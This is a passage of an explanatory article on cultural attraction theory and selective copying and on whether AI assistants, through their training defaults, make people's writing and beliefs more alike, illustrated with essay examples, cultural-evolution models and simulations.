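# Cultural attraction theory and whether AI assistants homogenize human beliefs and values

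## What it would mean for AI assistants to make people think alike

An AI assistant is a chatbot or writing tool that runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text. A few companies supply the assistants that most people use, and some researchers expect users' writing, and possibly their opinions and values, to grow more alike as a result. They call this homogenization. Cultural attraction theory, which anthropologists and psychologists developed to explain why stories and beliefs keep settling into similar forms, is one of two accounts of how homogenization could happen.

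Suppose a thousand people ask the same assistant to help with an essay on whether voting should be compulsory. Some state their own view in the request, but many type little more than the question. No two essays are identical, but most might make the same four arguments in much the same order, use Australia as the example, and end with a qualified yes. If these people had written alone, a few would have argued from scripture or from a grandmother's stories about life under a dictatorship. Whether they now *think* more alike is a separate question, because an essay written with help is weak evidence of what its author believes.

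### The worry and its scale

In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) worry that AI assistants will reduce the variety in people's wording, perspectives and reasoning. As an example of variety in reasoning, they cite how children sort animals. Menominee children, who are Native American, often group animals that share a habitat or depend on one another, while European-American children tend to group them by biological kind. Sourati and colleagues fear that assistants reproduce the most common ways of writing and reasoning and that users absorb them. The users' texts then become training data for later models, which would reinforce the narrowing.

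This kind of worry goes back at least to Plato, who feared that writing would weaken memory. Sourati and colleagues think AI assistants are different because people who learn a way of reasoning from a book or a school still have to absorb, adapt and apply it, whereas an assistant does the reasoning for them. They also think losing variety in how people reason would be harmful, partly because groups whose members approach a problem differently can do better than groups of the most able individuals. That last claim goes back to a mathematical model that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, and it holds under conditions that real groups may not meet. Sourati and colleagues don't treat all variety as good, however. Too much of it makes coordination and communication harder, and a shared standard language can reduce prejudice against people who speak a nonstandard dialect.

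AI assistants have enough users for the worry to matter. Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, said in November 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily. Use was also concentrated, with 44% of adults using ChatGPT, about a quarter using Google's Gemini, and about a tenth or fewer using each of Claude and Grok.

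The number of these people who use assistants for writing is less certain. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted a sample of conversations by topic and found that writing, practical guidance and information-seeking made up nearly 80% of them. Writing's share of messages had dropped from 36% to 24%, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and about two-thirds of the writing requests asked for changes to text the user had supplied. The amount of writing could still have grown, because total use was growing fast. Writing was still one of the three leading uses in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

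Surveys of students count people instead of messages, which brings them closer to the case of the thousand essays. For *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled 1,054 full-time British undergraduates in December 2025, and 94% said they had used generative AI to help with assessed work. Forty percent had asked for research ideas, and 39% had used it to structure their thoughts. A quarter had put generated text into their work after editing it, and 12% had put it in directly. Among American teenagers, the Pew Research Center found that 35% had used a chatbot to edit something they wrote. So the most common kinds of help leave the student to write the sentences, though an assistant that suggests the topic and the outline may already have determined much of what the essay will argue.

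### Why a model has defaults

A user who types only "help me write an essay on compulsory voting" leaves open the side to take, the arguments, their order, the examples, and the tone. Whatever the model produces on these unspecified points is the model default. A user who asks for a case against compulsory voting, based on the history of one country, settles some of these points, so the defaults govern only the rest.

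Defaults come from two stages of training. In the first, developers have the program predict the next word, or piece of a word, throughout an enormous body of human text. After each prediction, they adjust the program's internal numbers to make the word that followed a little more probable. The resulting model assigns a probability to every possible next word. It writes by drawing a word according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

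Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in the preprint of their article, traced part of the narrowing to this stage, because prediction "favors high-probability continuations, smoothing over outliers". But suppose 60% of human essays on compulsory voting are in favour and 40% against, and a single word, "yes" or "no", decides which side an essay takes. A model that had learned these proportions exactly and drew words according to them would write about 600 essays out of 1,000 in favour and 400 against, the same mixture as the human essays. The training texts may over-represent some groups of people, which would make the mixture wrong, but prediction alone would not have made it narrower.

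The way a model draws its words can narrow the range of its answers. Developers can set a number called the temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours likely words. The model raises each word's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4 answers "yes" 60% of the time. At 0.5, the probabilities are squared to give 0.36 and 0.16, and after rescaling "yes" comes up 69% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of "yes" approaches 100%, although four in ten human writers would have said no.

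The second stage of training can have the same effect at any temperature. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers ask people to rate the model's answers, then adjust the model to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If raters slightly prefer essays that argue for "yes", and the adjustment makes such essays five times as likely relative to the others, odds of 60 to 40 become 300 to 40, and the model writes in favour 88% of the time. This can happen even if no rater wants uniformity and each simply picks the answer that seems better. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of tuning reduces variety of style. They also note that the older model GPT-3.5 varied much less than people do on questionnaires about values, even when researchers ran it a thousand times at a temperature of 1. Low temperature cannot explain that result, so the narrowness must come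 from the model itself.

Sourati and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that assistants' defaults lean toward the norms of English-speaking, wealthy and highly educated people. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write to it mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). For many of them, the defaults may be fairly different from what they would have written unaided.

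### Four meanings of homogenization

Sourati and colleagues use one word for quite different findings. When an assistant polishes a text so thoroughly that nobody can guess the author's age from it, its wording becomes more like that of other texts. When people write with an assistant that developers have slanted toward one view of social media, their own opinions can move toward that view, but they may still disagree with each other as much as before. It helps to separate four things.

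Texts are alike in wording when they share vocabulary, sentence patterns and tone. An essay for compulsory voting and an essay against it can be nearly indistinguishable in this way. Texts are alike in ideas when they share arguments, examples or conclusions, even if their wording differs, as when two people make the same point in different languages.

The other two terms describe how a group's positions move. In a common shift, the whole group moves in one direction. In a loss of spread, the differences within the group shrink, whether or not its average moves. Suppose we place three users' views of compulsory voting on a scale from -1 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour). An assistant that moves all three 0.2 toward "in favour" causes a common shift. An assistant that draws each of them halfway toward its own position of 0.2 causes a loss of spread.

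| | Before | Everyone moves up by 0.2 | Everyone moves halfway to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | -0.6 | -0.4 | -0.2 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Supporter | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The standard deviation measures how far users typically are from their average. Adding 0.2 to every user's position changes the average but not the standard deviation, because the distance between any two users stays the same. Moving every user halfway toward a fixed point halves those distances. More generally, moving each user from *x* to *x* + *k*(*m* − *x*), where *m* is the assistant's position and *k* is the fraction of the distance moved, multiplies the differences between users by 1 − *k*. This can happen without changing the average. If the assistant's position had been 0, the three users would have ended at -0.3, 0 and 0.3,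 and their average would have stayed the same.

A common shift can do harm even when it preserves disagreement. Here it moved the undecided user in favour, which would decide a vote among the three. Researchers who record only yes or no can also mistake it for a loss of spread. If the thousand essay writers are spread evenly along the scale and everyone above zero counts as a yes, 500 say yes at the start, and two writers picked at random agree half the time. Adding 0.2 to every position raises the number of yeses to 600 and the chance of agreement to 52%. Adding 0.6 instead raises them to 800 and 68%, though the distances between the writers' underlying positions have not changed. The ends of the scale cause a similar but smaller problem. A user at 0.9 can move only 0.1 further, so a push of 0.2 brings that user closer to the rest.

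All of this applies to both texts and private beliefs, but one can converge without the other. A student may hand in the assistant's qualified yes because it reads well or looks likely to earn a good mark, and still oppose compulsory voting. About 42% of the undergraduates whom Stephenson and Armstrong polled thought AI-generated content would get a good mark in their subject. If many students do this, their essays converge but their beliefs do not. Somebody else may be convinced by an assistant's argument and later make the case in such personal words that comparing texts would not reveal the influence. To study beliefs, researchers therefore have to ask people what they think, preferably before and after they use the assistant, and away from it. Convergence in texts alone still has effects, because other people read them. Someone who reads a few hundred of the thousand essays could easily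 conclude that nearly everyone favours compulsory voting, and may adjust to a consensus that does not exist.

### Ideas as a population

That last possibility goes beyond the effect of one assistant on one user. Researchers in cultural evolution treat a culture as a population of ideas, habits and skills that people acquire from each other, and they study how common each of these is and how its frequency changes over time. Applying this approach to the essays means counting arguments instead of people. Suppose 200 of the thousand would have rested their case on a citizen's duty to vote if they had written alone, and 500 do so with the assistant. That argument has become more common and others have become rarer, and the question is why.

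Two rival explanations fit a rise from 200 to 500. The first is selective copying, in which people take some of what an assistant offers, leave the rest, and pass on what they took largely intact, so the ideas people choose most often become the common ones. The second, which cultural attraction theory develops, is reconstruction. Every person or model that handles an idea builds a new version of it from what came in and what was already there. These new versions tend to differ from the old in the same direction, so ideas that started far apart end up close together.

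## Selective copying and cultural attraction as explanations of culture

### Selective copying

*If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) uses baby names as a clear case of selective copying. Parents rarely invent a name. They copy an existing one letter for letter, so a name becomes common because many parents like it, and it hardly changes as it spreads.

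Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman in 1981, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in 1985, developed the mathematics behind this account by adapting biologists' models of how genes spread through a population to ideas and habits. A child gets genes only from its parents, but it can get ideas from teachers, friends or a broadcaster who reaches millions. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman worked out how each route affects the spread of an idea.

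Boyd and Richerson, and later the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, studied how people choose what to copy. Under content bias, people compare the available versions of something and adopt the one that works best or seems most believable. Under prestige bias, they copy people who are successful or have high status. Under conformist bias, they are more likely to adopt the majority's practice than if they copied someone at random. For example, if 60% of a village plants maize in rows and each newcomer copies one villager at random, about 60% of newcomers will plant in rows. With conformist bias, more than 60% will, so the practice becomes more common.

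These preferences only change how common an idea is, so, like natural selection, they need variation to act on. If every essay writer already bases the case for compulsory voting on a citizen's duty, a preference for one argument over another has no effect.

A popular idea also has to be copied accurately enough to survive being passed on, but a population can preserve a belief despite frequent copying mistakes if each person learns from several others. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, imagined learners who, one time in five, misjudge which of two beliefs another person holds. Suppose everyone starts with the same belief. If each learner copies one person, 80% hold that belief after one generation and 68% after two, and the population moves toward an even split. If each learner instead observes ten people and adopts the belief that seems most common among them,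 about 98% still hold the original belief after one generation, because the mistakes mostly cancel out.

Copying mistakes can even improve a skill. Henrich and Boyd considered a skill, such as making arrows, that everyone learns by trying to imitate the best person. Learners typically fall short by an amount α, but their results vary, with a spread measured by β. A lucky few therefore do better than the person they imitated, and the next generation imitates the best of those. Average skill rises when the number of learners is greater than *e* to the power (α/β − 0.577). If α is five times β, 84 learners are enough. Mistakes that go in different directions give people something to choose between, whereas cultural attraction theory is about changes that go in the same direction.

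### Reconstruction and the factors behind it

The anthropologist Dan Sperber thought that the comparison with genes misdescribed how ideas spread. *Author's presentation of Explaining Culture* (Sperber, 1996), a summary of the book that introduced cultural attraction theory, describes culture as a chain in which thoughts and public behaviour alternate. A storyteller's memory of a tale leads to a performance, the performance leaves a memory in each listener, and some listeners later tell the tale themselves. Listeners cannot copy the storyteller's memory directly, so each has to build one from the words and from what they already know. Sperber therefore treated exact copying as the limiting case, in which nothing changes.

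Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. A student taking notes writes the word correctly, probably without noticing the mistake. If she had copied the misspelling, she would have passed it on to anyone who borrowed her notes. Instead, she used the lecturer's version as a prompt and produced the spelling she already knew.

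Word meanings leave even less room for copying. A child can imitate the sound of "dog", but nobody can show her its meaning. When she hears an adult say "what a nice dog" while they are both looking at a terrier, she has to work out that the word applies to all dogs, not just terriers, and doesn't apply to cats. Children learn the word from different dogs but arrive at nearly the same meaning because they start with similar expectations.

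When people tend to change an idea in similar ways, its versions gather around one form, called a cultural attractor. If each person changed the idea at random, the versions would drift apart. Heintz (2018), in *Cultural Attraction Theory*, gives the example of Christine, who teaches Pierre her recipe for boeuf bourguignon. The recipe is too salty for local tastes, which Pierre shares, so he uses less salt. His version is closer to what everyone else cooks, even though he learned only the salty recipe and never chose between it and a milder one.

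The shared taste for less salt is a factor of attraction, a cause that makes some changes more likely than others. Such causes can lie in people's minds or in their surroundings. Claidière and colleagues point out that human colour vision makes one shade of red stand out, which keeps the meaning of "red" stable. No shade of indigo stands out in this way, so people's ideas of "indigo" vary more, but where cloth dyed with indigo is common, it can keep the word's meaning stable.

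In *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction*, Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz also distinguish global factors from local ones. The Earth's rotation affects what "day" means everywhere, while the plants that grow in one valley affect only the medicine practised there. People create some factors themselves, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists literacy and domesticated animals as examples. An AI assistant's defaults would be another, since other people made them and they are part of its users' surroundings. But most empirical research on attraction has concerned evolved features of the mind, according to the same encyclopedia, so there is less evidence about how human-made factors work.

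### Two pronunciations of "data"

Claidière and colleagues illustrate attraction with a small calculation that uses made-up numbers. In an imagined community, English speakers pronounce "data", a word borrowed from Latin, in two ways: "dar-ta", which sounds more Latin, and "day-ta", which fits English sound patterns better. A table, which Claidière and colleagues call an evolutionary causal matrix, gives the average number of new utterances of each kind that result from one current utterance.

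| | New "dar-ta" | New "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| From each "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| From each "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

Each pronunciation leads to five more of its own kind. But people who hear "dar-ta" often end up saying "day-ta", hence the 4, whereas people who hear "day-ta" rarely say "dar-ta".

Suppose that only one utterance in a thousand is "day-ta" at first. The 999 "dar-ta" utterances lead to 4,995 more "dar-ta" and 3,996 "day-ta", and the single "day-ta" leads to five more "day-ta". After one step, the share of "day-ta" has risen from 0.1% to 44%. It reaches 61% after two steps and 70% after three, and settles at 86% within 40 steps. If everyone says "day-ta" at the start, its share falls to the same 86%.

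To derive this figure, let *r* be the number of "day-ta" utterances for each "dar-ta". One step later the ratio is (4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 0.1*r*). The population settles when a step no longer changes the ratio, which means *r*(5 + 0.1*r*) = 4 + 5*r*. The 5*r* terms cancel, leaving 0.1*r*² = 4. So *r* is the square root of 40, or about 6.3, and about 6.3 out of every 7.3 utterances are "day-ta".

Claidière and colleagues use selection to mean that one form reproduces itself more successfully than another. Here both forms do so equally well, so the rate at which they reproduce themselves doesn't affect where the population settles. Replacing both fives with 50 would slow the change but lead to the same 86%. That percentage depends only on the 4 and the 0.1, which measure how often one pronunciation turns into the other.

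A second matrix from the same article shows selection. At each step, each A produces four As and each B produces five Bs, while each produces the other form only 0.001 times. If B starts at one in a thousand, it reaches only 0.15% after one step because there are so few Bs to multiply. It needs about 28 steps to make up half the population and ends up at 99.9%. If neither form ever produced the other, a population without Bs would never acquire one. "Day-ta", by contrast, would jump to 44% in a single step even if nobody had said it before, because every "dar-ta" can give rise to it.

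### Selection as a special case of attraction

Both processes can be represented in the same kind of table. When nearly all the weight is on the diagonal, which shows how much each form produces its own kind, the calculation reduces to the standard equation for natural selection. Claidière and colleagues conclude that selection is a special case of attraction, in which a form becomes common mostly by reproducing itself. The table can also represent conformity. In another of their examples, each item adds one of its own kind and removes 0.1 of the other, and a majority of 55% eliminates the minority in about a dozen steps.

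On this view, the useful question is how much of a form's spread was due to selection and how much to attraction, and the answer will vary from case to case. Claidière and colleagues expect copying to matter more for the sounds of words than for their meanings. They also expect it to matter less for the sounds of recently borrowed words than for those of other words, because speakers are still adjusting borrowed words to fit their own language.

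In the thousand essays example, suppose the assistant lists six arguments for compulsory voting and most writers pick the citizen's duty to vote. This is selection, because their choices make that argument more common without changing it. Suppose instead that a writer types in her grandmother's stories about life under a dictatorship, and the assistant returns a paragraph on the duty to vote that uses the grandmother only as an illustration. The assistant has turned one argument into another, much as "dar-ta" turns into "day-ta".

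The share that is due to selection also depends on how one counts. Henrich and Boyd use an equation that George Price published in 1970, which splits any change in a population's average into two parts:

*w̄*Δ*x̄* = Cov(*w*, *x*) + E(*w*Δ*x*)

Here *x* is the trait (for instance, 0 for "dar-ta" and 1 for "day-ta"), *w* is the number of descendants an item leaves, and bars mark averages. The covariance term measures selection and is positive if items with a higher *x* leave more descendants. The last term measures transformation, or how far descendants differ from the items they came from.

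In the "data" example, each "dar-ta" leaves nine descendants, counting both pronunciations, and each "day-ta" leaves 5.1. Once the population has settled, this difference lowers the share of "day-ta" by about eight percentage points per step, and transformation raises it by the same amount. By Price's equation, selection therefore works against the pronunciation that wins. Claidière and colleagues find no selection, because they compare only how well each form produces its own kind. By either method, "day-ta" succeeds because of transformation.

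### Weak selection and strong attractors

Henrich and Boyd used Price's equation to defend selective copying. They agreed with Sperber that people reconstruct ideas and that attractors can be strong, then asked what would happen if selection were weak but present.

Their example is belief about the Moon, on a scale from 0 (the Moon is a conscious being with moods and aims) to 1 (it is a big rock). Mixed views, such as that physical laws move the Moon while its colour expresses its mood, are possible but hard to keep in mind. In one simulation of 200 people, a learner who observed someone below 0.6 formed a belief half as far from 0 as that person's, and a learner who observed someone above 0.6 formed a belief half as far from 1. Learners were also 5% more likely to learn from people at 1 than from people at 0.

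The mixed views soon disappeared, and the population divided into two camps. Attraction then kept each camp's views fixed, and only the 5% advantage could change the camps' relative sizes. If views are spread evenly at the start, about 40% of people end up in the "rock" camp. If the odds in its favour then grow by 5% each generation, it includes 99% of the population after about 100 generations. Henrich and Boyd concluded that strong attractors turn a continuous range of beliefs into a few separate options, and that selection, however weak, then determines which one prevails.

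Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, replied that this result depends on treating attraction as certain. In the Moon model, nobody who learns from a member of one camp ends up in the other. Suppose instead that 5% of those who learn from a "rock" believer come to think of the Moon as a conscious being, while only 1% of those who learn from the opposite camp adopt the "rock" view. Without selection, the "rock" view would settle at about one person in six. With the same 5% selective advantage as before, its share would double to about one in three, still far from the whole population.

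Henrich and Boyd also assumed that selection favours one of the attractors. Acerbi and Mesoudi explain that if everyone instead admires people with a mixed view, that view still dies out. A mixed view of 0.5 lies below the dividing line of 0.6, so people who learn from its holders form beliefs closer to 0.

Claidière and Sperber built a model of smoking in which selective copying and attraction favour different habits. In the model, as Buskell (2017) describes it in *What are cultural attractors?*, people smoke between 0 and 30 cigarettes a day, and each new generation prefers to learn from those who smoke ten. As they learn, their habits tend to shift toward one of two attractors, one at a low number and one at 25. If there is no preference for ten-a-day smokers, the population comes to match the pattern of attraction. If the preference is moderate, people cluster at ten and also near the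 attractors, and if it is very strong, nearly everybody smokes about ten.

These models undermine the extreme position on each side. Selection can matter even when attraction is strong, but it can also be present without determining the outcome. Acerbi and Mesoudi find Claidière and Sperber's reply more convincing, but they note that modellers can choose assumptions to support either position. Only observation can show how often real learners cross from one camp to another.

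### Whether attraction adds anything new

Acerbi and Mesoudi object instead that if selection, conformity and prestige all count as attraction, the word covers every change that has a direction, and researchers in cultural evolution already had names and models for most of those changes. They recommend using attraction only for the transformation of ideas as people pass them on. Because this narrow meaning separates reconstruction from selective copying, it is more useful for asking how AI assistants might make people's writing or beliefs alike.

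But Acerbi and Mesoudi argue that even attraction in the narrow sense was not new, because it is identical to guided variation, which Boyd and Richerson described in 1985. In guided variation, people learn something from others, improve it by trial and error or by reasoning, and pass on the improved version. If everyone improves it in the same direction, the population converges without any selection.

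Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, argues that guided variation differs from cultural attraction because it separates copying from changing. In Boyd and Richerson's model, a learner first copies an idea as it is and modifies it later. Morin's counterexample is medieval monks, who often "corrected" apparent mistakes in the manuscripts they copied. The same habit sometimes restored the original text and sometimes introduced a new error, so it makes little sense to attribute preservation and change to different processes. Buskell agrees that guided variation and attraction differ, since attraction theorists place the transformation within learning itself.

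Morin also compares cultural transmission to a faulty photocopier that makes every copy slightly darker than the original. If someone keeps copying the copies, the sheets eventually turn black, and the machine then reproduces them perfectly. Anyone who saw only the black sheets would think the photocopier worked. Similarly, people may seem to copy faithfully because the traditions around them already have the form their minds would push other versions toward. To find out whether people copy or reconstruct, researchers need to give them versions far from that form.

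This reply seems right about individual learners, though records of a whole population may not show the distinction. The distinction can also depend on the unit of study. Someone who retells Cinderella in new words keeps the plot but rebuilds the sentences, so Acerbi and Mesoudi would call the retelling faithful in plot and reconstructive in wording. The same is true when an assistant rewrites a student's paragraph but keeps the argument.

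The balance between copying and reconstruction also varies by subject. People who want to tie a Windsor knot have to copy closely, because leaving out one of its ten steps can spoil the whole knot. Stories can change far more and still work. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas tested both processes with urban legends. When people retold the stories from memory, the disgusting parts survived better than the rest, and when people only chose which stories to pass on unaltered, they preferred the disgusting ones. Acerbi and Mesoudi note that choice appeared to have the stronger effect, because the less disgusting material disappeared completely when people chose between stories, while some of it survived retelling.

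Reconstruction does not always make a population more uniform, either, because people with different convictions can change the same text in different ways. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe a study of messages that Facebook users copied and pasted by hand, in which about 11% of copies contained changes. One message said that nobody should die because they cannot afford health insurance, and conservatives turned it into a complaint about government involvement in health care.

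Transformation reduces differences only when people's changes lead toward similar results. Copying may have produced more uniformity than individual modification did in prehistoric arrowheads. Those from Nevada came in a few standard types, while Californian ones from the same period varied widely. Robert Bettinger and Jelmer Eerkens suggested that hunters in Nevada had copied successful hunters, whereas Californians had adjusted their own designs by trial and error. A later laboratory experiment by Alex Mesoudi and Michael O'Brien showed that these two ways of learning can produce such patterns.

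### What an attractor explains

The word "attractor" has caused trouble of its own. Buskell finds four meanings in the literature:

- a pattern in how individuals change what they learn
- a point around which versions cluster
- a form that becomes more frequent
- a state in which the population settles

If attraction is the only process at work, the population often clusters around the values that people's habits shift toward. In the smoking model, people's habits shift toward the low number and 25 as they learn, but with strong enough selection the population clusters around ten.

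The "data" example has the same problem. Claidière and colleagues define an attractor there as any type whose relative frequency tends to increase. If a community starts with one "dar-ta" in a thousand, that pronunciation rises to 14%, so it counts as an attractor even though speakers are far more likely to abandon it than to adopt it. Defining an attractor by the pattern of individual changes gives the more sensible answer, "day-ta". That definition is also the only one of the four that points to reconstruction, because selective copying can make a form cluster, spread or settle just as well as reconstruction can.

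Some critics have called the theory circular because attraction theorists seem to identify an attractor by observing that a form is common and stable, and then to explain why it is common and stable by calling it an attractor. Scott-Phillips and colleagues accept that an attractor explains nothing. They compare it to life expectancy, which statistically summarizes many individual cases but does not cause anyone to live or die. The explanation has to come from the factors of attraction, which researchers must identify by some means other than the form's popularity.

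Evolutionary biologists have faced the same charge. Karl Popper complained that "survival of the fittest" comes close to saying that survivors survive, if survival is the only test of fitness. Biologists avoid this circularity by specifying what advantage a trait gives in a particular environment, a claim that evidence could contradict. Scott-Phillips and colleagues hold attraction theory to the same standard, but their examples meet it to different degrees. They suggest that many people distrust genetically modified food because it conflicts with an intuition that every living thing has a fixed essence. This explanation may be true, but researchers proposed it after the distrust was widespread.

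Morin's study of portraits is a better test. Psychologists already knew that people pay more attention to faces that look straight at them. If this preference influences art, portraits should increasingly face the viewer wherever painters are free to choose. Morin found such a trend in Renaissance Europe and in Korea under the Joseon dynasty, after norms about where sitters should look had relaxed. The prediction could have failed, so the explanation is not circular. But Morin concedes that the data cannot show whether each generation of painters altered its teachers' style or copied the portraits that people liked best.

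## How the two accounts can be told apart

The difficulty with Morin's portraits is general. Selective copying and reconstruction can both produce a population of similar, stable items, so the end state alone rarely shows which process produced it. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) simulated both processes in *Culture without copying or selection* to find out how else they differ.

### Three simulations

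In the simulations, a cultural item is a point in a square. Its two coordinates, each between -1 and 1, stand for measurable features such as the length and width of an arrowhead. At every step, a new population of the same size replaces the old one, and each new item derives from one old item, called its input.

The program can favour the centre of the square when it chooses an input and when it changes that input into a new item. Without selection, it draws one old item at random as the input. With selection, it draws two and uses the one nearer the centre. Under random change, which stands for copying error, the new item lands a short distance from its input, at most *k*, in any direction. Under convergent transformation, the new item usually but not always lands in the direction of the centre, and its distance from the input is between zero and twice the input's distance from the centre,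 so a typical change is as large as the input's distance from the centre.

Acerbi and colleagues first scattered 100 items at random and compared these rules. With convergent transformation and no selection, the items gathered at the centre and stayed there, even though they were not copied accurately. With accurate copying and no selection, the population's average drifted over the long run, because small errors added up even when *k* was only 0.01 and each copy was nearly perfect. Copying produced lasting stability only when combined with selection.

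In *A continuum of fidelity and selection*, Acerbi calls it probably unsurprising that items pulled toward the centre end up there. This part of the result matters because many researchers had assumed that a tradition can last only if people copy it accurately.

The second simulation mixed the two kinds of change. It still drew inputs at random, but each new item had a probability of 1 − *d*^α of undergoing convergent transformation, where *d* is the input's distance from the centre on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it underwent random change. With α at 0.1, an item halfway out had a 7% chance of convergent transformation, and an item one hundredth of the way out had a 37% chance. The population settled at the centre, and convergent transformation was more common when copying was more accurate. Random errors have no direction, so even a weak pull towards the centre determines where the population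 goes, and accurate copying then stops items near the centre from scattering again. The formula contributes to this result because it makes convergent transformation most likely near the centre.

*The Relationship between the Accuracy of Cultural Transmission and the Strength of Cultural Attractors* (Miśta, 2018) reports a similar result in a larger square with two attractors. About 39% of items ended up close to an attractor when copying errors were small, compared with 17% to 20% when they could be large. But in that model each item produces five variants, and those nearer an attractor are more likely to survive. Because this is selection among variants, the result is only weak evidence about reconstruction on its own.

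A weak individual tendency can also outlast fashions. In *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture*, Acerbi and de Courson (2025) combined a steady tendency toward one form with either conformity or the copying of prestigious people, whose own choices had no fixed direction. The steady tendency determined the outcome in three of the four cases, the exception being conformity on a question with only two answers. In that case, if 5% of the people who hold the other answer switch to the favoured one at each step, the favoured answer takes over only if more than about 44% of people hold it at the start. Below that, conformity keeps it at about 6%. If the switching rate is above 12.5%, the favoured answer always takes over.

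### Two signatures

In their third simulation, Acerbi and colleagues placed all the items in one corner of the square and tracked their movement to the centre. Under selection, the distance between an item and its input stayed about the same, because copying errors were similar in size across the square. The population therefore moved toward the centre in small steps. Under convergent transformation, the population moved most of the way at once, and the changes shrank as it got closer.

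The other difference was that population size affected speed only with selection, where populations of 1,000 settled faster than populations of 10. Selection can only use the variants that exist, and a large population is more likely to contain a good one. If copying errors follow a bell curve, the best of 10 copies lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Convergent transformation happens to each item separately, so the number of other items has no effect.

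Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, found the same effect of population size in a separate model, so it is the more robust of the two signatures. Whether changes shrink depends more on how the modeller represents attraction. In Mesoudi's model, people's alterations raise items by the same amount on average, wherever the items lie on the scale, so the average rises at a constant rate until it reaches the top. Shrinking changes are therefore good evidence of a pull that weakens as items approach the attractor, but changes of constant size do not rule out attraction.

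Some researchers have relied on a third clue, the shape of the curve that shows how a form spreads. Selection typically produces an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a slow end, whereas transformation produces a steady rise that levels off. Mesoudi considers this clue unreliable because transformation can also produce an S-shaped curve if people differ in how strongly they transform what they learn.

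Comparing groups that have no contact with each other is more informative. In another of Mesoudi's simulations, three groups of ten people could adopt an intuitive but useless practice or develop one of three lines of increasingly effective practices. When transformation favoured the intuitive practice, all three groups converged on it. When people copied the most successful member of their own group, the groups settled on different lines. But with a little migration between groups, selection brought them all to the best line. Similarity between groups is therefore evidence of attraction only if the groups had no contact. Users of one assistant in different countries don't meet this condition, because the assistant connects them.

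Sometimes a historical record is detailed enough to show the individual changes. Mesoudi cites a study of the sound holes in violins and their predecessors. The holes changed from circles in the 10th century to f-shapes in the 18th, which made the instruments carry sound much better. The changes from one generation of makers to the next were small enough to be accidents of workmanship, and there is no sign that makers changed the shape on purpose. Apparently they copied the instruments that happened to sound better. In the early 19th century, two makers, Savart and Chanot, redesigned the violin from scientific principles, but their instruments sounded worse and the designs died out.

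Experimenters, unlike historians, can switch selection off. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had groups of 20 AI agents solve arithmetic problems. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. In one version, wrong answers cost money, and each bankrupt agent was replaced by a new one whose instructions the model had rewritten from those of a profitable agent. Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a comparison version, the agents to be replaced and the instructions to be rewritten were chosen at random, yet accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, that rise could be due to chance, or rewriting by itself may tend to produce instructions that make agents work more carefully. The market version alone therefore can't show how much of its improvement came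 from selection.

Transmission chains have the opposite limitation. Each participant usually receives only one version, so nobody can choose between versions, and Mesoudi points out that most such experiments can detect only transformation. A chain that converges is evidence that reconstruction can produce a form, but not that reconstruction made the form common outside the laboratory.

### Three steps from one writer to the next

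None of the simulations of human culture included an AI assistant, so applying their results to one is an inference. An idea can pass from human text to a model, from the model to a user, and from that user to other people. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues argue in *Machine culture* that machines now generate, pass on and select cultural items, while people select among the machines. Copying, choice and reconstruction could therefore all occur along this route.

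**From human text to the model.** Training is mostly reconstruction. A model can reproduce some passages word for word, but it usually composes new text from patterns it has learned across many documents. Selection happens when developers decide which documents to include and when raters choose the answers they prefer. The raters' choices are selection during training, but they also shape the model's defaults, which then act as a factor of attraction on every later user. Some models also learn from text that earlier models wrote. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), the changes from one such generation to the next shrank as the models approached a common end state, which is what attraction predicts.

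**From the model to the user.** At this step, much depends on what the user does. A user who asks for ten titles and picks one is selecting, and one who pastes the assistant's paragraph into their own text is copying. The model is reconstructing when it turns a grandmother's stories into a paragraph about civic duty, and the user is reconstructing when they later explain that paragraph to a friend from memory. Researchers can find where the change comes from by swapping people and models. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) does this with chains of four stages, in which one participant plans a text and others write, review and revise it. Some chains have only people, some have only AI agents, and others have a person at just one stage. If texts became alike whenever an AI did the planning, regardless of who did the rest, the planning stage would be the likely cause.

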